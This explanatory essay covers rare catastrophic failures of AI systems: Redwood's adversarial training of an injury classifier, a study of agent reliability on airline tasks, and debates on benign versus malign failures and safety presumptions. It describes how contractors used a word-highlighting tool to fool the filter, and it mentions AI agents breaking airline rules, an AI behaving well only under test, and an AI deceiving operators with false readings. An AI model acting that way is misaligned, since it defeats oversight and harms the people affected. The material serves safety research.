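The researchers set the classifier to reject any sentence with an estimated probability of harm above about 0.2%. It then also rejected around a quarter of harmless sentences. The filtering barely reduced quality, since readers who compared filtered and unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered one about 49% of the time, and 50% would have meant no loss.

The filter reduced the share of sentences containing a new injury by a factor of 800, from 2.4% to an estimated 0.003%. That estimate depends on only two missed injuries, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. At 0.003%, a system producing a billion sentences a day would still produce 30,000 sentences containing a new injury.

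Those results came before any adversarial training. The researchers then paid contractors to write passages that described injuries but that the classifier would still accept, and used the language model GPT-3 to reword them. Later they gave the contractors a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. These methods added nearly 19,000 passages to the training data. The results below come from the final version of the paper by Ziegler and colleagues.

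| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary test passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Adversarial training made the classifier harder to attack but didn't measurably improve it on ordinary text. Doubling the time an attack takes, to 44 minutes, is also weak protection against someone who needs only one failure, because most people determined to find one could spend that long.

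The team wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. Ziegler, who posts online as dmz, writes in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022) that they fell well short of that goal. He also regrets that the first announcement was too positive in tone. After the paper came out, a colleague spent about 40 minutes with the tool and found a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, to which the classifier gave a 0.1% probability of injury.

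Ziegler suspects that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' habits. The team retrained the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool, so contractors could use the same trick many times. The contractors also wrote mostly borderline cases, because their instructions rewarded a low classifier score rather than an obvious injury. He also blames the small models, which failed to learn even the attacks in their training data. In his view, the experiment shows that a team that makes many mistakes won't easily achieve robustness, but it gives little evidence about how well a better attempt would do.

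Nate Thomas, one of the paper's authors, argued that a stronger model should be tested by how easily someone can find a failure by attacking it, since a passage designed to fool one model will naturally fail to fool another. He was answering Quintin Pope, who had reported under Ziegler's post that GPT-3 missed the exploding eyes when asked directly but caught them when told to go through the passage step by step. The experiments with KataGo, whose defences often failed against new attacks, support Thomas's view.

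### Whether agents have become more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues studied how reliable AI agents are when no one is deliberately attacking them. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA's 165 tasks required agents to look things up on the web and work with files. In τ-bench, agents dealt with simulated airline customers and could change bookings or issue refunds. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

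The researchers had the agents do each task five times under the same conditions. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made the tools fail at random. They used twelve measures to assess four properties: whether agents behaved the same way each time, whether they coped with changes, whether their stated confidence matched their results, and how much harm their errors would do.

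Accuracy can hide large differences in the first property. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a given task, then

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

Two agents that are both right 80% of the time can differ in consistency. If one always succeeds at 80% of the tasks and always fails at the rest, its consistency score is 1. If the other succeeds in four runs out of five on every task, its score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. A company can find out which tasks the first agent fails at and give them to somebody else. It can't do this with the second agent, which may fail at a task it completed the day before.

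Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with a moderate gain on the airline tasks and a barely visible one on GAIA. Agents often succeeded at a task on some attempts and failed on others, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, yet many did worse when the researchers merely reworded a request. Recent models' stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely on average, but on GAIA they became no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

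Safety improved more. The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often, and most of the violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

This is good news about frequent, moderate errors, but we can't learn much about rare, severe ones from such a small study. Each agent attempted 26 tasks five times, for a total of 130 runs. Even if all 130 were independent and none contained a severe violation, the rule of three would only put the rate below about 2.3%. Also, an AI model judged the violations, and it can make mistakes.

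Another limit of the safety score is that the worst violation counts only four times as much as a minor one. The score is one minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, as does one that commits the worst kind in 1%. That ratio may be fair for an agent handling airline refunds, but it would be far too low for one at a waterworks.

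Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because behaving safely 99% of the time doesn't make up for catastrophic harm in the other 1%. They want companies to set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a supervised trial to real work, and to investigate incidents as airlines do.

### Whether fixing problems as they appear is enough

Most software improves because developers investigate each incident and fix its cause. Wentworth wrote *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, the post with the fire insurer, largely to argue that this can't work for advanced AI. Someone he had been talking to seemed to hold two beliefs that Wentworth considers incompatible: that most of the risk lay in rare cases, and that developers could remove most of it by fixing problems as they came up.

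The person argued instead, in a reply under the post, that a product becomes valuable once its failure rate falls below some threshold, which may be very low. Hardly anyone would use a word processor with a 0.1% chance of losing their work. A product with that failure rate might get 1% of its possible market, while a rate of 0.01% might get it half and a rate of 0.001% nearly all. Revenue from each improvement funds the next, so ordinary testing and repair can reach the threshold in some fields even if they never remove every fault.

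This account fits word processors well, because people can tolerate the failures that occur before the software reaches the threshold. It fits less well when the threshold is one failure in 36 trillion uses. At a billion uses a day, a fault that affects one use in a trillion would appear about every 1,000 days. If developers learn about it only when it appears, they get a chance to repair it about every three years, each time after a catastrophe. They would need other ways to find such faults, such as looking for near misses or attacking their own system.

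A single failure can also ruin a firm before it can fix the fault. A reply to another reader's question about rare faults in automated trading described Knight Capital, then the largest high-frequency trader in US shares. According to this account, on August 1, 2012, somebody accidentally connected a program that generated random test orders to the real market. The firm fixed the problem in about 45 minutes, but by then it was ruined. The mistake was in how staff installed the trading software, so testing the software more thoroughly wouldn't have helped.

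### Mistakes and harmful aims

Wentworth's critic thought AI systems were quite likely to make stupid mistakes, perhaps bad enough to cost lives, and didn't expect repairs to prevent every serious one. The disagreement was about existential catastrophes, such as human extinction. The critic argued that mistakes and random behaviour are very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, so the danger comes from a system that is trying to cause one. Such a system would have no earlier catastrophe to learn from, so it would have to be very good at handling new situations. It would then also handle rare cases well, so they would no longer be the main problem.

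The first step is plausible if a catastrophe requires the system to get many things right. Suppose it takes 20 separate actions, and a malfunctioning system has a one in ten chance of taking each one by accident. If those chances are independent, the chance of all 20 is 10⁻²⁰. A capable system that was pursuing the catastrophe, and succeeded at each action 90% of the time, would have a 12% chance. Accidental catastrophes are so unlikely here because the actions are independent, and they no longer are when the system takes them all for the same aim.

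The last step is weaker. The main objection, which the critic raised, is that a system's abilities might carry over to new situations when its aims don't. Wentworth agreed, saying that even a system with unlimited data and computing power, which could predict everything perfectly, would still need people to tell it what they wanted in a way that led it to do what they meant.

Wentworth and the critic ended up closer to agreement than they began. Wentworth thought the chance that advanced AI would turn out aligned by default was at least 20%, and possibly much higher. The critic accepted Wentworth's extreme case as a reason to work on the problem, but not as a prediction that things would go badly.

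Christiano had made a similar distinction in 2018 between benign failures, where a system isn't capable enough to handle a situation, and malign ones, where it competently pursues the wrong goal. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case, but had some hope of eliminating malign ones. Ziegler reached a related conclusion from Redwood's experiment. The classifier could fail just by misunderstanding a sentence, and even a system trying its best might do that. The catastrophes he fears most, such as an AI breaking into a data centre and showing its operators false readings, require skill. He thinks a system with that much skill should find it easy to avoid causing them, given the right training.

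That is a reason to treat the two kinds of failure differently, but it doesn't make mistakes safe to ignore. A program can do great harm without having any aim, as the one that ruined Knight Capital did. The harm a mistake can do depends on what people have connected the system to.

The critic's argument also leaves out people who want to cause harm. A model can help someone build a weapon without pursuing any goal of its own or making a mistake. The user supplies the plan and repeats any step that fails, so the harm doesn't depend on a series of unlikely events, as an accident would.

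### A presumption against any catastrophic rate

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, is stricter, treating any catastrophic failure rate above zero as "presumptively unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise". Researchers can't ethically test a system until it causes a disaster, and the disaster might be irreversible. An AI system might also behave well only because it is being tested, so a clean test result is weaker evidence for it than for a valve.

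No number of tests can show that an error rate is exactly zero, so every general-purpose model falls under this presumption until an analysis lifts it. But Navaie concedes that no finite set of tests can fully assure a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs and outputs are practically unlimited. If "exhaustive" has its usual meaning, nobody could lift the presumption for such a model, and the rule would amount to a ban. It would also leave out the harm done by whatever people use instead, which was the main reason to accept imperfect driverless cars.

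It is easier to defend the same paper's principle that evidence should be stronger when the potential harm is more severe or harder to reverse. Navaie cites aviation's 10⁻⁹ as an analogy rather than a target, since AI alignment has no reliable base rates or complete list of ways to fail. Under this principle, the same model can need more evidence for some jobs than for others. A few thousand test drafts may be enough for letters that a clerk checks.

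Much stronger evidence may be hard to find now. Navaie examined ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is small, so the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and only one person classified the papers.

Engineers at the waterworks wouldn't need most of this evidence if they fitted a valve that physically can't release a dangerous amount of chlorine, whatever dose the model sets. The valve is simple enough to analyse almost exhaustively, and with it in place, the model's error rate would mainly affect the quality of the water treatment. Engineers would still have to make sure that too little chlorine couldn't cause an outbreak, perhaps with a separate alarm.

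Once a model's answer has reached someone who wants to build a weapon, the developer can't contain it. The developer has to rely on the model's refusals and on filters like Redwood's, and people can attack both as often as they like. It therefore seems reasonable to presume that the model is unsafe to release until the developer shows otherwise, even if the evidence can never be exhaustive.
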